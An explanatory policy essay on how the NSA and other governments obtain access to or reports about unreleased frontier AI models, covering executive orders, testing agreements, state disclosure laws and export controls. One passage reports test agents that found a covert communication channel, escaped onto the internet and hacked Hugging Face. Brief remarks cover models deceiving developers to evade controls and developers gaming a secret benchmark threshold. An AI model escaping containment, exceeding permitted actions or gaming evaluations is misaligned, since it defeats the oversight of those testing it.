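The FBI saw Google's files because an engineer had stolen them. Since June 2026, the NSA has had a more direct way to learn about American AI research, because the government now asks labs to hand over their most capable models before release. The NSA cannot legally steal an unreleased model from an American lab, so the arrangement depends on the lab's agreement.

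### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The government was worried about models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Anthropic had delayed the model's public release and given a preview to 150 organisations that work on cyber defence. Anthropic hoped they would fix the flaws before foreign attackers learned of them.

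Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark to test how well AI models can hack. A model that passes a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has passed, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, CISA and others.

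Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early. These partners might be banks or power companies that need to find their own weaknesses before hackers do.

The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give it to other trusted partners. If a lab then gave those partners a month with the model, the government could see it two months before the public. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, called the shorter period a "game changer" because labs could now comply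 without delaying their releases.

The framework is a poor way to learn about models that a lab never releases. A developer may ask about any model it is developing, but the 30 days of access are counted back from a planned release date. A powerful model that a lab used only for its own research would have no such date.

### What a lab can and cannot decline

A lab can refuse to give the government access but can't refuse the label, as Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, has pointed out. The order does not explain how the NSA would judge a model it had never seen. Once a model is on sale, the agency can test it like any other customer. Before then, the agency would have little information about the model if the lab refused to cooperate, so the lab could probably avoid the label until release.

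The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets no deadline for the NSA to answer a developer. The government will share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer that disagreed with the NSA might have to dispute test results it had never seen.

The order attaches no penalty to the "covered model" label, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini considers a model with that label a strong candidate for export controls, which restrict sales of sensitive technology to foreigners.

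Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 to impose a licence, but they keep whatever powers other laws give them, including export controls. The clause is often described as a ban on licensing, which overstates its scope. Wilson Sonsini adds that the President can still demand information from companies about technology that matters to national security. The Biden administration did so with AI developers under the Defense Production Act of 1950.

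### The CAISI agreements

The labs were giving models to the government before the order. On 5 May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed earlier ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased advanced models.

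Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, because testers learn little about whether a model could write a computer virus if it refuses to try. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. An NSA specialist could therefore have tested an unreleased model through CAISI before June, though NIST does not name the agencies involved.

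The executive order moved the most sensitive judgement, about hacking, from CAISI, a civilian office, to an intelligence agency. CAISI had other setbacks too. The White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, in April after four days in the job, and in May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order.

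Members of both parties objected. Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, since outside researchers build on it (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to justify the changes.

CAISI has still published some assessments. NIST, which now abbreviates the office's name as CAISSI, lists assessments of two Chinese models released after the order, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. It is easier for the government to publish the weaknesses of a Chinese model than those of an American one, especially if the American developer supplied its model in confidence.

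### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials presented the framework to companies at the White House. Those present agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the administration does not plan to publish it.

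Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security facilities, few people could use them, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which leaves out early and purely internal ones.

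The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, although the executive order contains no such exception. Officials told the companies that they were considering adding open-weight models later, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. The exclusion is odd for security, because a developer can withdraw a dangerous closed model but can't recall an open-weight one that thousands of people have downloaded. The NSA loses only early access, since it can download the model on the day of its release without asking anyone.

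A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers were never likely to volunteer.

### "All the models"

Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. He did not name any company or say whether a lab had given the NSA an unreleased model. As DiMolfetta points out, Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running.

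"Access" could mean that the NSA sends questions to a model on the company's own computers, runs a copy inside a government facility, or receives a model only to test the security of classified networks. If the model stays on the company's computers, the company can see how the NSA uses it and cut off access, but once the NSA has a copy of the weights, the company has to trust the agency's promises.

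The NSA also uses released or partly released models for its own work. DiMolfetta cites New York Times reporting that the agency was experimenting with versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

### The encryption episode

The fullest public evidence of the NSA's influence over the labs concerns cryptography, the mathematics behind the codes that protect bank transfers and private messages. According to VandeHei, the labs had not broken any of these codes when they alerted the NSA to their progress, but they believed they plausibly could if they used enough computing power.

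Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries a Reuters report, based on two anonymous sources, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, traces how the story came out. These were the main events:

- **October:** Anthropic put its cryptography research on hold, according to one of Reuters' sources.
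- **November:** Google's research came almost to a standstill.
- **30 November:** The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had paused as well.
- **2 December:** The NSA and technology companies announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than experts had believed. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.
- **3 December:** The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request.
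- **5 December:** OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they were restricting customers' ability to use their models to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography.
- **6 December:** Axios published VandeHei's article, and Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much broader restrictions.
- **8 December:** The NSA said that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports".

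The restrictions Reuters described would require people in the AI industry to hold government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users could do, and give the NSA a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery. The NSA had shown the proposals to the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

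VandeHei went further, reporting that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the process to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or his sources. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes at least one public case, in which the government used export controls in June to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company had strengthened their security. If VandeHei was counting those two, there may be few others.

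The NSA's denial is narrower than it first appears. In the full statement, which Lotz quotes, the agency said it was working with the labs against foreign spies so that the labs could develop their technology "at full speed with confidence". *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) adds that the agency did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for more. The NSA could have asked for a pause in one dangerous field and still believe that it was not slowing technology in general.

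Comments by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also made the reports more credible. He said on a podcast released on 6 December that the government was right to decide how companies did such sensitive work and who could see the results. He called encryption a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong. He seems unlikely to have defended this authority if the government had made no request.

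Critics doubt that a pause can work. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research themselves: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The labs also employ many foreigners, who might be unable to get clearances. One source said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large technology companies and independent experts have argued that such controls would hurt national security.

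The government has a stronger case for a short pause than for lasting controls. A few months would give banks and software companies time to switch to newer encryption. Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sped up their own plans after the December warning. A permanent clearance system would do less good once other countries' models could make the same discoveries. The United States tried to control encryption software in the 1990s but failed.

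### Consent and the NSA's two jobs

Executive Order 12333 lets agencies collect information about United States persons who consent, so the NSA does not need a new surveillance power to test a model that a lab hands over. Because the lab agrees to the testing, there is also no wiretap or secret search for a court to approve.

The NSA still needs a reason to do the testing. An American model's hacking ability is not foreign intelligence, so the agency's job of intercepting foreign communications would not justify the tests. Its other job, protecting the government's most sensitive computer systems, is a better basis, because it can't defend military networks against the best AI hacking tools without knowing what they can do. Executive Order 14409 adds an explicit instruction from the President to measure these abilities.

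On 5 June Trump signed a related directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing threatening foreign AI technology. For American companies it prescribes "deep, proactive partnerships" instead. The NSA's AI Security Center and other agencies are to help willing companies protect their technology, for example by sharing intelligence about threats, vetting staff, jointly attacking models to find flaws, and securing data centres. The NSA may learn a good deal about a lab through this work, but only if the lab agrees to take part.

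The NSA's defensive work and its eavesdropping are hard to keep apart once it has a model. If a lab lends the agency a covered model for the benchmark and the model finds an unknown flaw in a popular brand of router, the NSA's defensive staff would want the manufacturer to fix it, while its eavesdroppers might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it against routers in Beijing. The lab might also object to the NSA using a borrowed model for espionage. Executive Order 14409 calls for "appropriate" conditions on how the government uses the models, but the framework is secret, so the public can't see what those conditions are.

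Some of the proposals that Reuters described would need legal authority as well as a lab's consent. The NSA needs no special authority to ask a lab to pause its research or share a discovery, as long as the lab can refuse. But a binding duty to show the NSA every significant finding would need a basis in law. Section 3 of the June order probably does not provide one, because it disclaims any mandatory clearance for publishing models. The government might turn to export controls, which the Commerce Department has traditionally used for cryptography.

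### When acquiring a model counts as collection

A lab can't consent on behalf of the Americans whose personal information is in its training data. Under ODNI's 2024 guidance, an agency that acquires a model has not usually "collected" that information. Whether it has depends mainly on whether the agency has the ability, authority and intention to get the data in its original form, either directly or by reverse-engineering the model. Feldman considers this sensible because agencies usually receive a finished model without its training data.

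The guidance suits ordinary commercial purchases better than the early tests of covered models. If a lab gave the NSA a version without safeguards, as labs often do for CAISI, that version might also lack the filters that stop the model from repeating personal details. The NSA would still not have the original data, but it might be able to extract more of that data from the model. Wilson Sonsini and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both raise the possibility that the government will also want to know about the training data. If a lab handed over that data, the NSA would find it much harder to claim that it had collected only a model.

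The usual rules do apply if the agency trains the model further on information about Americans. Feldman works through what would happen under the Defense Department's manual:

- **Keeping information.** An agency can generally keep information about Americans that it has not yet evaluated for no more than five years. If the agency had to delete one document from the training data, it might have to throw away the whole model or train it again from scratch.
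- **Searching.** The guidance suggests that the rules on searching a database may apply to questions put to the model. An analyst might need a written justification for each one, even if the answer contained nothing about an American.
- **Sharing.** Anyone who used the model might need permission to see every document in its training data, which could run to millions.

Feldman calls the result a "regulatory asymmetry", because an agency faces few of these problems if it buys a model and doesn't modify it. An agency can also connect an unmodified model to a separate database, which keeps the sensitive records where officials can search and delete them. But Feldman warns that this setup can be slower and less capable than a model trained for the job, and that agencies often can't inspect how a developer trained the model it sold them. He proposes exempting a model if the agency can show that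 the model does not memorise or disclose personal information.

His proposal is reasonable for low-risk uses, but it relies heavily on tests that can miss problems. A model that never repeats anyone's private details in 10,000 trials might still repeat them when an analyst asks an unusual question. ODNI promised to review the guidance every six months but had not published a revision when Feldman wrote in 2026.

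The guidance also does little to protect the labs. It protects people whose information is in the training data, but testing an unreleased model mainly reveals the developer's own secrets, such as how far ahead of its rivals it is. Labs must instead rely on whatever terms they negotiated when they agreed to the test.

### How free is the labs' consent?

A lab deciding whether to share a model with the government also deals with it as a customer and a regulator. Anthropic is also challenging in court the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

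NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements. Most of those policies are instructions to agencies, such as making the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay", so a company can't easily tell what it must do to comply. Declining a voluntary test should not count against a lab, but its lawyers could not guarantee that.

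The government showed in June that it could use its regulatory power to take a lab's best models off the market, as it did with Anthropic's. In July OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6, and Google gave officials access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Both companies had already agreed to CAISI testing, so they might have cooperated anyway, but any executive planning an expensive launch would have noticed what happened to Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how that episode affects companies' willingness to comply with the order.

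The labs also have their own reasons to cooperate. The NSA can warn them about Chinese spies and help to secure their data centres, which few companies could do as well alone. If a model later helped criminals to attack a hospital, the developer could point out that the government had tested it. The labs themselves approached the government about code-breaking, and Altman's support for the government's authority in that field sounded willing.

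The pressure on labs resembles the Army's pressure on ITT to join SHAMROCK in 1945. But the telegraph companies handed over their customers' messages, while a lab that submits a model mostly hands over its own secrets. A lab also has far better lawyers and more public influence than most people the government asks for consent.

The Supreme Court held in *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), a case about a car search, that consent must be voluntary in light of all the circumstances and not the result of threats, even implied ones. A lab that shared a model because it wanted the NSA's help would clearly meet that standard, but one that did so because an official had hinted at export controls might not. But Executive Order 12333 does not define consent, and a lab can't sue to enforce the order, so a court may never have to decide whether a lab's consent was voluntary.

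Anthropic's experience suggests that an AI company can refuse government demands, but with serious consequences. It declined to relax some restrictions on military uses of its models and has been in a dispute with the Pentagon since, yet the NSA made its own arrangements to keep using Mythos. Government agencies do not always act together and can even hinder each other. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of the administration's export-control dispute with Anthropic.

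The labs' consent is probably genuine enough to satisfy the executive order, but it is a weak safeguard against a government that wants more. A lab is in the strongest position when it can afford to lose federal contracts and has no launch coming up, which is rarely true of any of the biggest labs.

### Expertise and secrecy

The main argument for involving the NSA is that nobody else in government can do the job as well. VandeHei writes that it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models thoroughly and deal with an encryption crisis. Its specialists know which attacks work against real networks, and they can compare a model's methods with secret techniques that civilian testers have never seen. Budd, who wanted CAISI to keep publishing, also praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and asked the administration to let the two work together.

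There is also a good argument for keeping the benchmark itself secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order but accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Developers could also train their models to score well on a published test, or just below the threshold.

Hickok objects to how much else is hidden. The order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Outsiders can't use freedom of information requests to learn the criteria or results. By contrast, when the government approves drugs or checks car safety, it publishes criteria and keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Smaller AI companies may not know where the threshold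 is or whether officials apply it consistently. Hickok also fears that the government could favour some companies over others, because it helps choose which trusted partners get the most capable models early.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate the world's most important technology. Civil liberties groups distrust the administration more broadly. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration has gutted the agencies it would need and is too open to outside interests. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) contends that NSPM-11 gives only "lip service" to privacy and civil liberties.

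Secrecy also does not guarantee that the models are safe from theft. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could attract hackers. A spy who got into the right government facility might find several labs' unreleased models there, instead of having to break into each lab.

The reasons for hiding the tests do not apply to most of the framework. Without revealing any test questions, the government could publish how long the NSA may keep a model, whether it may use one for espionage, who can see the results and how a developer can appeal the label. It could also publish how many models it has examined and how many releases it has delayed, much as ODNI already publishes statistics on surveillance under FISA.

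## Laws and agreements that make labs report to government

Labs can decline the NSA's tests but must file any reports the law requires. As of December 2026, no federal law requires American labs to report regularly on their most capable models. Their main reporting duties come from California and the European Union, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027. The reports go to civilian offices, some of which may pass them on.

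### The federal rule of 2023

The federal government had a reporting rule for 15 months. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to demand information from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences.

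These companies had to tell the Commerce Department what training they planned, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The duty began with training, so it covered models that a lab never meant to release.

Commerce surveyed companies in early 2024 and that September proposed a permanent reporting rule. It would have required labs to report every quarter on anything they planned for the next six months and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. Many Republicans argued that Biden had stretched a law about defence supplies to regulate commercial software. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never finished the rule.

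In January 2024 Commerce also proposed a rule requiring cloud companies, which rent out computers, to check the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help hackers. Amazon would have had to report DeepSeek for training such a model on its computers, but not Anthropic. Like the surveillance laws, the rule distinguished between foreigners and Americans, and a lab's British subsidiary would presumably have counted as a foreign customer. The rule was still a proposal when Biden left office.

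### What labs must report now

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | The EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starts** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| **Who reports** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter duties above 10^25 operations |
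| **Where** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| **Serious incidents** | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| **Regular reports** | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus a registration renewed every two years | Notice within two weeks when a model reaches the higher threshold, and technical documents on request |
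| **Internal-only models** | Covered | Covered if the lab develops or runs them at least partly in New York | Mostly not covered |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

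The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, addresses "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

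The law's definition of a reportable incident includes the theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. If Chinese spies copied Anthropic's best model and used it for research, Anthropic would not have to tell California. New York's definition is the same.

An incident from July 2026 shows how much reporting duties depend on the wording of the law. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them running an unreleased research model, with some safeguards turned off. According to Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, the agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models. Nobody seems to have been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. SB 53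 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, but not during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI was testing hacking rather than deception, so it could have argued either way about whether this provision applied. It published an account of the incident anyway.

California's SB 53 deals most directly with unreleased models by requiring quarterly summaries. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A lab can't avoid this simply by assessing nothing, because it must also publish and follow a plan for managing such risks. But it can choose a different reasonable schedule, a change that in New York would need the state's agreement.

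California's legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis. For a company that has over $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that amount.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a lab's contract with a federal agency, so a secrecy clause in an NSA contract might excuse a lab from reporting an incident to California. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so state officials reading the reports may learn little about how intelligence agencies use the models.

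### New York's registration system

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53 but adds registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November 2026 and that developers have until 1 January to complete it. An Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027.

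A privately held lab has to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and anyone who did in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. This information could help officials judge whether a foreign government controls a lab, which affects the lab's status as a United States person. But Anthropic, which has been publicly traded since November 2026, has to name only a majority owner, if it has one, so its filing could omit a large foreign stake.

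The office can make rules and require further information in the disclosure statement. It got its first full-time employee in September, according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, so it has had little time to build expertise. On 17 November the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

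Congress could still displace both states' rules, but it does not appear to have done so. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. California and New York would both accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents. A lab could then satisfy California by reporting only to a federal office, but it would still have to send New York a copy.

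### Reports to Brussels

The EU's AI Act covers American developers that offer models in Europe. If training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that point or learning that it will. The Commission could therefore hear about a model while the developer is still training it.

However, the Act mostly concerns models that companies put on the European market. Its preamble excludes a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights. A lab in San Francisco that used a model only to speed up its own research would have a good argument that it had no obligations under the Act for that model.

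Most of the large American labs have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out how to comply with the AI Act. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights. The European AI Office could therefore learn of a theft that a lab would never have to report to California. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the Act.

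### The White House Accord

The closest federal substitute is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of promises that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the title is broader than it sounds.

On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know what the auditors will check.

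The commitments are voluntary, so missing the deadline would not break any law. Lying about an audit might violate SB 53, which prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Auditors could see far more than a quarterly summary contains, including internal models and test results. But they work for the company, and unless the January standards require them to send their findings to officials, the government may learn only that an audit took place.

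### Surveys, investors and shareholders

Several older civil powers can also produce information about labs:

- **Industrial surveys.** The Commerce Department can use the Defense Production Act to send companies compulsory questionnaires about industries that matter to national defence. Ignoring one can lead to a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. Commerce could ask labs much of what Biden's order asked, provided that Congress keeps renewing the Act.
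- **Investment review.** The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of departments led by the Treasury, examines foreign takeovers and some smaller foreign stakes in companies with sensitive technology. It can ask about a lab's research, customers and security, but only when a foreign investor is involved.
- **Securities filings.** Publicly traded companies must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The Attorney General can delay this for national security reasons. The theft of a leading model's weights would probably qualify, so shareholders might hear of it even though California's emergency office did not.

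Securities filings are public, so an agency can read them without special access. But they contain the least information about research, because a company has to tell investors about a new capability only if it matters to the business.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 export controls gave the government considerable influence over what a lab told it. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off access to the models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude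 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Surveillance rules do little to stop a business partner from volunteering what it knows about a lab, and a partner may know much more than a foreign spy.

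The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks said the flaw could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and minor. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, the flaw alone hardly justified a worldwide shutdown.

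Commerce's legal basis was also doubtful. It used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has regularly sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries but applied to all foreign nationals. Customers who query a model never receive its weights or code, and Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service that export rules did not cover. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. A customer sued on 23 June.

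On 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks, Commerce let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In his first letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements, as Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports.

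Anthropic's promises went well beyond SB 53. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company committed to giving the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, assigning staff to work with the testers, quickly reporting serious misuse, and sharing its reports on attackers before publishing them. Some of this continued existing work, and Anthropic presented it as cooperation it wanted, but it announced the commitments on the day it got its products back. Like the NSA's framework, the commitments don't cover models that a lab never releases.

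### Whistleblowers

Employees can fill some of these gaps. SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the lab has broken the law, they can tell California's attorney general, "a federal authority" or a manager with power to act. The lab may not punish them for doing so or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

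Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give whistleblowers monthly updates and brief their directors every quarter. This partly addresses the problem in a hypothetical emergency that Wasil and colleagues describe, in which alarmed staff didn't know whom to call.

The protection is narrow. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, and an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety may not qualify. Such employees can still use California's general whistleblower law if they report a suspected violation. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend mainly on the state's ordinary employment law.

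SB 53 does not define "a federal authority". The phrase clearly covers the FBI and could also cover an intelligence agency. An OpenAI safety researcher who believed an internal model was about to cause a disaster could probably call the NSA without losing her job. But the law protects only the researcher, and the NSA would still need its own authority to keep what she told it about an American company.

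### Can a filed report reach an intelligence agency?

The two states have different rules on passing reports to other parts of government. California's attorney general and emergency office may send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The clause allowing this does not mention the quarterly summaries of internal use. The law restricts those summaries to staff with a specific need to know, so the emergency office would have a hard time justifying regularly sending them to the federal government.

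New York's rule is looser. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the state may send incident reports and summaries of internal use to "other governmental entities". When deciding whether to do so, it may consider trade secrets and national security but does not have to. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), describes the power to share incident reports as discretionary. The phrase "other governmental entities" does not obviously exclude intelligence agencies. A lab that writes one summary for both states should therefore assume that federal officials may see it.

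Suppose a lab files a summary with New York saying its internal model has become unusually good at breaking into industrial control systems, and the state sends the summary to the NSA. State law would allow this, but Executive Order 12333 would still apply once the NSA received it. Because the lab was required to file the summary, the NSA could not easily claim that the lab had consented. The summary isn't foreign intelligence either. The agency might keep it for its defensive work, or as counterintelligence if the lab also described an attempted theft by foreign spies. It could not build up a file of such summaries just to follow the lab's progress.

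The NSA also could not get around these limits by asking New York to collect information for it, but that rule is hard to enforce if a state official offers the reports without being asked.

The FBI is more likely to receive such a report, because it can accept one even in an assessment and may then pass it to the NSA.

Filings with federal agencies can reach intelligence agencies more directly. The Defense Production Act restricts the disclosure of confidential survey answers, but the President can lift the restriction for national defence. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, helps review applications for export licences. The law also requires the Director of National Intelligence to analyse the threat from each deal in foreign investment reviews. That analysis is mainly about the foreign buyer, but an intelligence office may well read a detailed description of the American company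 while preparing it.

The NSA could see reports that American labs send to the European Commission under the AI Act. The Act requires European officials to protect trade secrets, but American law lets the NSA spy on the Commission because it is a foreign organisation. An analyst reading officials' messages about trade policy might come across an American lab's incident report. This would be incidental collection as long as she had not targeted the officials in order to study the lab.

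Sharing reports can help because a financial regulator with a small AI office can't easily judge whether a model could shut down a power station, while the NSA probably can. Narayan argues that states could exchange confidential AI reports through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would help officials notice a pattern that one state might miss. But more copies would make the reports easier to steal, and labs that expected their reports to circulate widely might tell the states as little as the law allows.

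Outsiders would struggle to find out how often this happened. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests, and neither reporting law requires the state to tell a lab that it has passed one on. California's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, but it will contain only anonymous, combined figures.

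## The United Kingdom: MI5, GCHQ and British AI firms

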